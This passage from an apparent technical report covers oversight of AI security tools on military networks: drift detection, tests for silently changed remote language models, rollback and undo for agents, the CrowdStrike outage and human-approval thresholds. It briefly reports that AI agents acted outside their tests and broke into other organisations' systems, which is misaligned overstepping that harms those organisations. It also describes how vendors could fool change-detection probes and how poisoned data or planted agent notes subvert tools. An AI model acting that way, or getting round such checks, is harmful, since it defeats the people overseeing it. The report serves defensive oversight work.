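Counts for narrower categories are more useful. If a detector usually flags 30 malicious email attachments a week and then flags none for two weeks, attackers may have stopped sending them, but the administrator should probably run some test files through the detector. Attackers can also manipulate the counts. The DoD guide warns that they may flood an AI system with junk data or drive up the cost of monitoring it.

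Analysts' overrides, such as closing an alert as false or reopening a case the tool dismissed, record human judgement that alert counts don't capture. A rise in closures may be the first sign that a tool has started to misclassify new legitimate software. A fall could mean either that the tool has improved or that analysts have stopped checking. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts cope with long streams of poor alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the tool's own severity scores. They suggest measuring the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If overrides fall while that share rises, the administrator should suspect fatigue before concluding that the tool has improved.

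### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can also compare each new input with the training data and withhold the tool's verdict if the two are too different. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this that would detect that a malware classifier was ageing before its accuracy collapsed. The method borrows from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that measures how well a new case conforms to earlier ones. Barbero and colleagues later made the method practical and tested it more strictly.

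1. Before the classifier enters service, engineers set aside some labelled files for calibration.
2. They give each of these files a nonconformity score *α*, which is higher the less the file resembles others of its class. Many classifiers draw a boundary between malicious and harmless files, and a file near the boundary gets a high score.
3. When a new file arrives, the classifier gives its verdict as usual. The software computes the file's score *α\** and compares it with the scores *S* of the calibration files in the class the classifier chose:

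$$p=\frac{\text{number of scores in } S \text{ that are at least } \alpha^*}{\text{number of scores in } S}.$$

4. If *p* is below a threshold for that class, the software rejects the verdict and quarantines the file for an analyst.

Suppose a classifier calls a file harmless, and 12 of the 1,000 harmless calibration files have scores at least as high. Then *p* is 0.012, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so an analyst would have to look at the file. Engineers choose the thresholds in advance by trying many combinations on the calibration files. Barbero and colleagues looked for the highest F1 score on accepted files while rejecting less than 15%.

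Researchers trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on apps from the next four years. The full dataset contained 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious apps. When no verdicts were rejected, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With rejection, two versions of the rejection method kept the F1 score of accepted verdicts above 0.8 for two years. Over the full four years, the average F1 rose from between 0.44 and 0.48 to between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version.

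The classifier's own probabilities were a poor substitute. When the team rejected apps that the classifier had labelled with low probability, the average F1 was only 0.39 to 0.53. A vendor's "confidence score" may therefore be of little use against drift, because a classifier can give a wrong label a high score when its training data included no files of that kind.

Barbero and colleagues also report an F1 of zero for the rejected apps under two versions, which means that the classifier would have missed every rejected *malicious* app. Their conclusion that it would have misjudged all the rejected apps goes slightly too far, because F1 takes no account of harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes. Some rejections may therefore have wasted an analyst's time on harmless apps that the classifier would have judged correctly.

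The workload of inspecting rejected files is a bigger obstacle. Rejections averaged about 26 a day, well within the estimated capacity of 80. But the collection contained only about 142 apps a day, roughly the number of files for one computer in the Navy's cost model. At similar rates, a network of 10,000 computers could produce a quarter of a million rejections a day, although many would be copies of the same files. Barbero and colleagues also tried thresholds that kept rejections below 10%, but these led to more errors among the accepted files. On a large network, the rejection rate may be most useful as a warning sign. If it climbs from 10% to 20%, the model is probably ageing, even if nobody can inspect every rejected file.

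Some drifting malware will go undetected. When the score is based on the boundary between malicious and harmless files, a malicious file that falls far on the harmless side looks typical of harmless files, so the software accepts its classification as harmless. An attacker who knew the method could design malware to fall there.

The 2017 evaluation made drift look easier to detect than it is. It imitated drift by joining two separate collections of apps, which left a gap between training and test data almost four times as large, by a standard measure, as in the later, more natural data. The original method had to retrain the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on the later collection. The fastest new version took 11.5 hours. It needs the classifier's scores and a set of labelled files outside the training data, so a customer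 could perhaps run it if the vendor exposed the scores.

### Detecting changes to a remote model

An administrator cannot check the hash of a language model that runs on another company's servers. Asking the model the same question twice doesn't show whether it has changed, because an unchanged model chooses its words partly at random and can give two different answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers. The administrator sends the model about 25 prompts, roughly ten times each, and stores the results. Later the administrator does the same again. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If *A* is the average match within the old collection, *B* the average within the new one and *C* the average between the two, the distance is

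$$D=A+B-2C.$$

If the model has not changed, new answers should resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and *D* should be near zero. Suppose *A* and *B* are both 12 tokens and *C* is 10, so *D* is 4. To test whether this could be chance, a program pools the old and new answers, then splits them at random and recalculates *D* 1,000 times. If only 20 of the splits give 4 or more, the probability of such a result without a real change is about 2%.

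In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed to save money or modified to leave a hidden mark in their text, though it was much weaker against the mildest form of compression. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except with closely related models, where its power was about 75%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published model, and some differed more than an entirely different model's answers would have.

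Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible token, and some services give customers the highest ones. The team sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of these probabilities. They vary a little between requests, so the test averages several requests and uses the same kind of shuffling to judge the difference.

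Three methods were compared on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. In the table, AUC is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What each check uses | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts with answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |
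| Log probabilities | One letter, with a one-token answer | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Of the three methods, the fixed questions are closest to a known-answer test. They did nearly as well as the log probabilities, and the margins of error overlap, so the clear advantage of the newer log-probability method is its lower price. Chauvin and colleagues also designed the benchmark themselves and deliberately chose small changes. Gao's test would probably do better at detecting larger changes.

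The team then checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public and none in the 19 OpenAI services. No one outside the companies could confirm the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

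Only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the probabilities. A company can also withdraw the access the test needs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from some models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. A dishonest vendor could recognise the letter "x" and keep an old model to answer it, so an administrator should vary the prompts and make some look like normal work.

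Newer methods need less access to the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts where a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, and reports similar accuracy at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest text-only method. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues for customers who have their own copy of the model. The test ranks one answer from the remote service among about 100 from the local copy, and the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Researchers have also begun to test companies that resell access to other firms' models, as in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026).

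All of these tests detect change without showing whether it is harmful. A new graphics processor in the data centre can trigger the same signal as a sabotaged model. It makes sense to run a lightweight check every hour and follow a positive result with a known-answer test on the agent's actual work.

### Planting test attacks

A planted attack is a harmless imitation of a real attack that testers release on the working network. Because the testers know when and where they released it, they can tell whether the tool missed it without waiting for a label. A planted attack also checks things that a laboratory test leaves out, such as whether the sensor was connected and whether an analyst read the alert.

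Total failures show up quickly. If a tool normally detects half of the planted attacks, it has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row. Gradual decline takes much longer to confirm. At ten planted attacks a week, an administrator would need about nine months to collect the 390 cases for one side of the earlier comparison. Repeating the same attacks would allow a paired test, but an analyst, or a tool that learns from the network, may come to recognise them.

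Like laboratory tests, planted attacks measure recall only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to imitate. They also need careful records, with access limited to a few people, because analysts who know the schedule will behave differently and an intruder who knows it could pass off a real attack as part of the exercise.

### The logs an administrator needs

Most of these methods require records that only the vendor's software can produce. A log of alerts alone is inadequate because it omits everything the tool accepted.

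| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Version or hash of the model, detection rules and standing instructions behind each verdict | Linking a change in behaviour to an update |
| The input, or a hash and a pointer to a stored copy | Running the same case through another version |
| The score and the threshold as well as the verdict | Seeing scores shift before verdicts do |
| A random sample of inputs that raised no alert | Checking for missed attacks when new information arrives |
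| Inputs the tool rejected, skipped or failed to finish | Telling a quiet network from a broken tool |
| Every update and settings change, with its time and author | Separating the vendor's changes from the administrator's own |
| For agents, each instruction, each source of data, each action and the setting it replaced | Comparing what the agent did with its task, and reversing it |

Keeping everything would be expensive. At 200 bytes per event, 1.5 billion events a day would fill 300 gigabytes, not counting any stored files. Keeping all alerts and a thousandth of the other events would cost far less and still leave 1.5 million accepted events a day to search later. Few missed attacks will turn up in a purely random sample, so the events kept should also include more of those that scored just below the threshold.

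The DoD guide gives little help with these choices. Its two lists of security controls, one for AI systems in use and one for monitoring them, include none from the standard family on audit logs. The lists do call for logging the use of privileged functions, which would cover some of an agent's actions. The department's general logging rules also still apply, but they would not necessarily require a vendor to record a model's score or version.

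An agent's own log needs independent confirmation. If the software that writes it is faulty, or an attacker has taken over the agent, the log may omit the action that matters. The administrator should collect records from the firewalls, mail servers and computers on which the agent acts, and store them where the agent has no permission to change them.

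## Stopping, rolling back and restarting a tool

Good records may show an administrator that a tool has failed, but Norton also wanted administrators to be able to back the tool out and restart it. "Backing out" can mean four operations, and a vendor that offers one may not offer the others.

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
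| Stop | The tool takes no further action | Everything the tool has already done | A switch that works even if the tool or the vendor's servers do not |
| Rollback | The tool returns to an earlier version | The tool's changes to the network | A saved earlier version and its settings |
| Undo | A setting or file returns to what it was before the tool acted | Damage that followed from the action | A record of the action and of what it replaced |
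| Repair | Damaged systems work again | Losses that nobody can make good | Backups, spare equipment and people |

Suppose a tool that runs playbooks receives an update at midnight. At 2 a.m. the new version misclassifies a supply server's nightly backup as data theft and isolates the server by adding a blocking rule to a firewall. An administrator notices at 5 a.m.

Stopping the tool keeps it from isolating a second server. Rolling it back to the previous day's version, which would have recognised the backup, keeps the mistake from recurring. But the supply server remains isolated after both steps, because the rule blocking it is on the firewall. The administrator has to delete that rule. Three hours of requests for spare parts also never reached the server, and its backup is incomplete, so somebody has to resend the requests and run the backup again.

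The order of these steps matters because, if the administrator deletes the rule while the faulty version is still running, the tool may isolate the server again within seconds. Stopping the tool also removes the network's automatic defence, so it helps to have an intermediate setting in which the tool raises alerts but takes no action. A tool that stops halfway through a playbook may also leave work unfinished, for example by cancelling a user's old password without issuing a new one.

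A safe undo removes only the tool's own rule. If a colleague had blocked a real attacker at 3 a.m., restoring last night's copy of the whole firewall configuration would remove that block too and let the attacker back in.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's endpoint detector, Falcon, received two kinds of update. New versions of the detector carried its machine-learning models, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules written by CrowdStrike's engineers arrived separately and much more often. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional hearing that the company released 10 to 12 rule updates every day, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2024). Customers who stayed behind on versions still received new rules immediately.

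In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this led to the crash:

1. The definition of the new rule type listed 21 input fields, but the detector's code supplied only 20.
2. Tests didn't expose the mismatch because every test rule accepted any value in field 21, so the detector never had to read it. The same was true of the first rules that customers received.
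3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in field 21. The program that checks rules before release approved it, because that program also assumed 21 inputs.
4. The detector tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. It lacked a check against reading past the end of the list, so it tried to read an invalid part of memory. Because the detector runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

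The crash came the next time Windows notified the detector of this kind of data exchange, so loading the new file on one ordinary computer would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) acknowledges that the company instead relied on its checking program, a stress test from March, and the success of four earlier rules.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. According to Meyers, it had gone to all customers in one session. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

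Withdrawing the file protected computers that connected later, but it did little for those that had already crashed. They had saved the faulty file to disk, and the detector loads early during start-up so that malware cannot load before it. Many computers therefore crashed again before they could download the correction. *CrowdStrike Cyber-Case* (Dumitru, 2026) cites press reports that some customers restarted machines as many as 15 times, hoping the correction would download before the next crash.

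On the remaining machines, somebody had to delete the file by hand. The instructions in Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message* begin with forcing the computer off and starting it in safe mode, which loads only essential software. If the disk was encrypted, Windows might then ask for its recovery key. An organisation that kept its recovery keys on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first.

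Microsoft soon offered a USB tool that automated the steps (*New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices*, 2024). Somebody still had to take the drive to each machine, and Dumitru notes that the method failed where administrators had disabled booting from external devices for security. Many military computers probably have the same restriction. At ten minutes per machine, a network of 10,000 crashed computers would need about 1,670 hours of work, or about ten eight-hour shifts for each of 20 technicians.

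By 29 July, the number of Windows detectors online had returned to about 99% of its level before the update. CrowdStrike says this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The count includes computers that never crashed, so it does not show how many of the 8.5 million that crashed were still broken. Meanwhile, CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) reports that attackers sent phishing messages about the outage and distributed a malicious ZIP file. Administrators therefore have to check that a fix is genuine, even when they are in a hurry to repair a tool.

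No learned model caused this failure. CrowdStrike calls the rules "separate and distinct" from the detector's AI, and Meyers testified that AI made no decision in the release. The models on customers' computers were better protected than the rules because they arrived in staged releases that customers could postpone.

The CrowdStrike case still matters for learned tools because much of the damage came from how the company delivered the change. A vendor that sends a retrained model to every customer at once takes a similar risk, and the model may be harder to check beforehand. An engineer can write a check that counts input fields, but no equally simple check can establish that a new model will not interfere with a ship's engine software. Administrators should therefore ask a vendor about every way it can change a tool's behaviour, including rules and remote settings as well as new versions.

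### Effects on military networks

There is little public evidence that the CrowdStrike outage affected US military networks. General Charles Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on the day of the outage that every report he had received showed no impact on operations. DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage* reports that the Navy and Marine Corps said they had no interruptions. Transportation Command and the Pentagon's inspector general also reported no problems, and the Defense Health Agency said it didn't use the affected software. The Army and Air Force had not replied when DefenseScoop published, and the Defense Department declined to discuss the state of its networks, citing security.

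These statements suggest that operations continued, but they do not rule out crashes on military computers. MeriTalk noted at the time that CrowdStrike protects critical assets for the Pentagon and its suppliers. The outage did reach civilian agencies, and at the hearing Representative Andrew Garbarino named several, including CISA, which is responsible for helping others defend their networks. Breaking Defense's *Joint Chiefs Chairman says DoD operations not affected by widespread CrowdStrike ‘glitch’* (2024) reports that Brown expected adversaries to see such failures as a way to "put sand in our gears".

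### McAfee in 2010 and SentinelOne in 2025

A faulty McAfee update in April 2010 more closely resembles a malware classifier's mistake, because the tool acted on a false verdict. The update's virus definitions identified svchost.exe, which Windows needs to run many of its services, as a virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) reported the fault on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. When the antivirus removed the program, the computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections.

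Many organisations distributed McAfee's updates through a central management program. Bruneau (2010) reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that this program seemed to have spread the fault faster and then could not reverse it, because the broken computers were no longer on the network. One reader expected to have to walk to 1,000 machines with a USB stick to roll back the update.

The repair shows why rollback and undo need separate tools. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, an administrator first installed a small file that suppressed the false detection and then restored svchost.exe from quarantine. The first step changed only what the antivirus would detect in future, so the second was needed to bring back the missing program. If there was no quarantined copy, the administrator had to get one from elsewhere. Another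 of Bruneau's readers delivered the corrective file remotely with a start-up script, but this worked only on machines that still had svchost.exe.

SentinelOne's customers had a different problem on 29 May 2025. Their endpoint detectors kept working, but administrators couldn't log in to the console that controlled them. SentinelOne (2025) blames an automated process in a system it was about to retire. The process compared the company's network settings with an outdated record, flagged the settings as wrong, and "restored" an empty table of routes. Without routes, the company's servers had no instructions for where to send traffic.

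The process deleted the routes at 13:37 UTC. Engineers found the cause within an hour but had to restore some routes by hand, which took until 20:05. During this time, customers also couldn't reach the service through their own software. SentinelOne did not email all of them until 18:27, and it finished processing the delayed data at 10:00 the next morning. Its customers on the US government cloud were unaffected.

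An administrator who could stop the tool only through that console would have had to wait more than six hours to stop it. A military unit therefore needs a stop switch that works locally, without the vendor's servers. The outage is also a warning about automatic restoration, which can do serious damage if nobody has checked the backup it uses.

### Staged updates and automatic reversion

CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages. A small "canary" group receives a rule first, and the company watches for crashes and sudden increases in false alarms before extending it to larger groups, called rings. If a problem appears, the company rolls the rule back. If the first ring had contained 1% of the affected machines, and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the rules. Meyers said the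 company's main changes were to testing and staged release.

Microsoft now requires antivirus vendors in its partnership programme to release updates gradually, monitor the results and test their procedures for handling incidents, according to its post *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). It also announced a preview of a way for security products to run outside the core of Windows, where a similar error would be less likely to crash the computer. Meyers had defended access to the core because it lets a detector see more and makes the detector harder for an attacker to disable.

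An administrator can add a local ring of test computers. One of Bruneau's readers did this in 2010 and said it had served the organisation well. A few machines are enough to reveal a fault that crashes nearly every computer, but if a fault affects one computer in 100, ten test machines have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires about 300. The test group should also include every type of computer the unit depends on. McAfee's fault mainly affected one version of Windows, so a group without that version could easily have missed it.

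Machines that crash at start-up also need a way to recover by themselves. Microsoft's post describes a Windows feature that looks online for a fix after repeated failures to start. A computer on an isolated network could instead keep the last working set of rules on its disk and load it after, say, two failed starts. This would respond only to crashes, so it would not help with a detector that starts normally but has begun to miss attacks. An attacker might also crash a detector on purpose to bring back an older version with a known weakness, such as the flaw in Cylance's antivirus. The list of versions a computer may return to should therefore exclude any with serious known flaws.

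The main objection to staging is that every delay leaves computers without the newest protection. The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026) reports defence companies' view that AI models can now combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. It suggests that owners of exposed systems may have to install patches before evaluating them, then roll back any that fail. This suggestion concerns software patches, but the same argument applies to detection rules.

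Even a short delay in installing updates can help. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rule after 78 minutes in July 2024, so a customer who had held it back for two hours would have avoided the failure completely. A delay works only if someone else receives the update first, so the vendor still needs a canary group. Installing updates immediately relies on being able to roll them back, and the computers that crashed in July 2024 could not download the correction.

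Whether to delay an update depends on how much harm each kind of failure does. Suppose a network suffers one disastrous update every five years, which takes 5,000 working hours to repair, and a short delay would prevent it. The delay saves an average of 1,000 hours a year. If an intrusion takes 20,000 hours to clean up, the delay is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than one extra intrusion every 20 years. A public web server under constant attack might well exceed that rate, while a computer that controls a ship's machinery and has no internet connection probably would not, so it makes sense to give them different update schedules.

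Short delays help much less against gradual faults. If recall drops from 50% to 40%, there are no crashes for anyone to report within two hours, so administrators still need known-answer tests to detect the drop.

### When an earlier version does not help

Rolling back a tool is useful only if an earlier version was sound. For example, a vendor might retrain a detector on the first of every month, using all the files it has collected since 2024. If an attacker slips false examples into the collection in mid-March and the vendor finds out in late September, every version from April onwards will have been trained on them, so returning to August's version would not help. The last clean version, from 1 March, would not have been trained on any new malware from the nearly seven months since, which is a serious gap given how quickly Barbero's Android classifier aged.

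The vendor could instead remove the false examples and retrain the model, if it can identify them all. Either remedy requires a record of which data went into which version. A tool that learns continuously from the local network is even harder to repair, because it may have no earlier versions unless somebody regularly saves copies.

When a language model runs on another company's servers and that company retires it, nobody else can bring it back. Instructions that worked well with the old model may work badly with its replacement. As a fallback, an administrator could keep a model with public weights on the unit's own hardware, although it may be less capable, or return to fixed playbooks and manual work.

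Even if the old model is available, restoring it may not restore the agent's earlier behaviour, which also depends on its standing instructions, the software it can use and any notes it keeps between tasks. If an attacker has planted a note listing a hostile internet address as a maintenance contractor's, the earlier model may rely on it too. The administrator should therefore save the model, instructions, software and notes together, and check the notes before restoring them.

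Reversing a setting does not recover what is lost when a tool deletes the only copy of a file, sends a secret to the wrong address or cuts off a soldier's radio during a fight. Vendors can avoid some of these losses by designing tools to quarantine files instead of deleting them.

Another safeguard is to make changes temporary. Juniper's routers let an engineer make a change that expires after ten minutes by default unless the engineer confirms it. If the change cuts the engineer's own connection, the engineer can't confirm it and the router returns to its previous settings. An agent's changes could expire in the same way, which would help in Stanton's example of the infantryman because nobody would have to find the faulty setting first. But ten minutes without a radio could be far too long, and an attacker who knew that isolation was temporary might wait for it to end.

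### Research on undo for agents

The Army wants an undo function and a kill switch for its agents. Researchers have begun to build and measure such functions, so far mostly outside military networks. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that find and repair faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair leaves the service worse off, the system reverses it before trying another. On two sets of test faults, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, but because the tests compared whole systems, they don't show how much of the improvement came from undo.

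*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler method that blocks dangerous commands and saves a snapshot of the computer's files before the agent acts. If the action fails, the software restores the snapshot. In Yan's tests, the method blocked every high-risk command and reversed every failed change, adding about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each operation. That delay would be acceptable for most administrative work. But restoring one computer's files cannot reverse an instruction the agent has already sent to a firewall or a radio.

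Undoing a long series of actions is also harder than undoing one. The software normally has to reverse the latest action first, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. If *a*₁ to *aₙ* are the agent's actions in order, the complete undo is

$$(a_n\circ\cdots\circ a_1)^{-1}=a_1^{-1}\circ\cdots\circ a_n^{-1},$$

where the operation on the right comes first. The formula applies only if every action has an inverse and nobody else has changed the system in the meantime. Small failure rates also add up. If an agent has taken 50 actions and each reversal works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 will work only about 61% of the time.

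An administrator should therefore test the undo function on a copy of the real network while other people are making changes to it. A vendor's demonstration that reverses a single firewall rule would be little evidence that the tool can reverse everything an agent changes overnight.

### Restarting the tool

After stopping a tool and reversing its harmful actions, the administrator has to decide when to restart it. The following procedure covers both ordinary detectors and agents.

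1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the model file or its hash, the rules, settings and logs, and any notes an agent has kept. Do this before reinstalling anything, because a fresh installation may erase the only record of the fault. If lives or essential communications depend on a quick repair, save what is possible and repair first.
2. **Find the cause.** Repeat the case that went wrong on an isolated machine, then change one component at a time. If the old rules with the new model produce the same error, the model is probably at fault. Check for an attacker as well as a mistake.
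3. **Choose a version to trust.** It should predate the fault, or contain a correction that somebody has tested, and have no serious known weaknesses. If poisoning is the cause, its training data must also predate the tampering. Confirm the hash with the vendor through a contact the unit already knows, in case an attacker is offering a false fix.
4. **Test it.** Run the usual known-answer tests and add the case that caused the failure. Test the stop switch and the undo function as well.
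5. **Return it in stages.** Begin with alerts only, then allow the tool to act on a few computers that the unit could manage without, and extend it from there. Decide in advance what would make you stop again.

Finding the cause may take longer than the unit can wait. CrowdStrike published its preliminary review five days after the failure and its full analysis after 18 days. An administrator may therefore have to restart a tool knowing only which component to leave out. Restarting is reasonable if the tool passes its tests without that component, but its powers should stay restricted until the vendor has explained the fault.

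A tool that makes no errors in its first stage may still make many when it runs on the whole network. Suppose it runs on 100 computers for a week, or 700 computer-days, without wrongly isolating any. By the same rule of thumb as for false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3 wrong isolations per 700 computer-days, which would be about 43 a day on 10,000 computers. Running the tool for longer in alert-only mode on more of the network would provide stronger evidence at little risk, since the administrator can count the isolations it would have carried out.

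The administrator should also run the events from the outage through the restarted tool, because an intruder may have entered while it was off. Units that have rehearsed these steps will probably recover faster. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that federal agencies do not always plan for such interruptions or test their plans. A useful exercise would be to switch off the tool and the vendor's console without warning and time how long the unit takes to restore an isolated server.

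## Deciding which actions a tool may take alone

A restarted tool that only raises alerts cannot isolate the wrong server, but it cannot stop an intruder either. Before letting it do more, the administrator has to decide how much human involvement each action needs. There are four degrees of autonomy, and in practice they differ most in what happens when nobody responds.

| Degree | Who carries out the action | What happens if nobody responds |
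|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person | Nothing |
| Action after approval | The tool, once a person agrees | Nothing |
| Action with a chance to veto | The tool, after a set wait | The tool acts |
| Action alone | The tool, immediately | The tool has already acted |

GHOSTCREW, an Army tool for red teams, predicts routes of attack and recommends responses, but the operatives make the final decision, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025).

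A tool can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. D3 Security sells software that investigates and responds to alerts, and the company's *From Alert Overload to Automated Triage* lists four modes. Even in the most autonomous mode, customers can require approval for commands above a chosen level of risk. The mode that D3 ranks lowest runs fixed playbooks without AI, but a playbook that runs without a person also acts alone. Administrators should therefore ask what a product may do unattended, whether or not it contains AI.

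### Speed and human judgement

Norton argued in 2019 that people slow down the defence, and attackers have become faster since then. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The methods were familiar, but the agents let attackers work faster and target more organisations. CISA did not say how many incidents it had seen.

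MeriTalk also cites research by Elastic, a security vendor, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic has a commercial interest in faster responses. But if the average is right, at most 27% of attackers took longer than half an hour, so an approval that takes that long would usually come too late.

The Army rehearsed this problem at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 with 14 technology executives. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, faster than human defenders could respond (Army release via EIN Presswire, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). The group discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army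 Cyber Command, told reporters that if AI only augmented people, the Army would be "more behind than we believe".

Some of the delay comes from seeking authorisation rather than from checking. If an analyst recognises an attack in two minutes and then spends an hour looking for an officer who may authorise a response, the unit could save most of that time by giving someone on every shift the authority in advance. CISA recommends naming such people. After the exercise, Eubank made a related distinction between human, machine and organisational speed.

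The main argument for human approval is that people have information the tool lacks. An analyst can call a computer's owner and learn about a new backup service. An officer may know that a server is supporting an operation tonight and that cutting it off would do more harm than the intruder would. People can also notice when an attacker has caused a tool to isolate an important system, which might be easier for the attacker than attacking that system directly.

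The agent itself may also be a security risk. Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, warned that vulnerable agents would give adversaries more to attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had acted outside their tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Sok called one of these incidents a "reality check".

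### When reviewers cannot keep up

Human approval protects a network only if the reviewers have time to examine what they approve. Suppose a tool proposes 600 actions in an eight-hour shift and a careful check takes five minutes. Three analysts could check 288. If every action needs approval, the other 312 wait, and any real attacks they were meant to stop continue. If the tool acts unless somebody objects within ten minutes, it carries out most of those 312 unexamined. The analysts could also clear the whole queue by spending less than half the necessary time on each proposal. The records would then show human approval for every action, even though few were adequately checked.

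Army Cyber Command may already have a similar problem. According to Military Times reporter Ceder, Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so the agent produces roughly 60 days' worth of human work each day. Even if checking the work takes only a tenth as long as doing it, checking each day's output would take about six people. The command's teams of agents check in with people daily. Unless the output is unusually easy to verify, one person's daily check can cover only a sample or a summary. A check at the end of the day also cannot prevent a harmful action taken that morning.

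An administrator can test reviewers by planting wrong proposals in the queue, aimed at dummy machines so that an approval does no damage. If reviewers reject 10 of 50 planted proposals, they are stopping only about 20% of the tool's mistakes. As with overrides, a low rejection rate on ordinary proposals could mean either that the tool is good or that reviewers rely too much on a bad one. Tracking the time spent on each approval also helps, since nobody can check an owner, a log and a maintenance schedule in four seconds.

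### A threshold for acting without waiting

Whether a tool should wait for approval depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the threat is real, the loss *C* from acting when it is not, and the extra loss *L* from waiting when it is. We assume for now that a person would reach the right answer after the wait, and that a real threat would require the same action anyway.

Acting immediately does unnecessary harm only if the threat is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting does harm only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *pL*. The tool should act without waiting when

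$$(1-p)\,C < p\,L, \quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose a tool detects a possible intruder on an office laptop. Isolating the laptop by mistake loses one hour of work, and waiting while a real intruder uses it loses 20. The tool should isolate the laptop if the probability of an intrusion is above 1/21, or about 5%, so isolation can be justified even when the laptop is probably harmless. For a critical server, a mistake might lose 500 hours and waiting might lose 100, which raises the threshold to 500/600, or about 83%.

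These costs are guesses, but the rule does not need very precise ones. If wrongly isolating the server cost anywhere from 250 to 1,000 hours, the threshold would be between 71% and 91%, so a tool with 30% confidence should still wait.

A working undo function lowers *C*. If an administrator could always reconnect the server quickly, a wrong isolation might cost 20 hours instead of 500, and the threshold would fall to about 17%. If undo worked only nine times in ten, the average cost would be

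$$0.9\times 20+0.1\times 500=68,$$

and the threshold would be about 40%. Most of the remaining cost would come from the one case in ten in which undo failed. A narrower action can also lower *C*. For example, blocking the server's connection to one suspicious address leaves it available to everyone else, although the intruder may have another address.

The rule also shows what poor review does. Let *e* be the share of wrong actions that reviewers approve. Waiting then prevents only part of the harm, and the threshold becomes

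$$p>\frac{(1-e)\,C}{(1-e)\,C+L}.$$

If reviewers approve 80% of wrong actions, as in the planted test above, the server's threshold drops from 83% to 50%. If they approve everything, it drops to zero, because waiting for approval delays actions without preventing any mistakes. The lower threshold does not mean the tool is safer. If approval has become a formality, the administrator should usually reduce the number of proposals or add reviewers before considering more autonomy.

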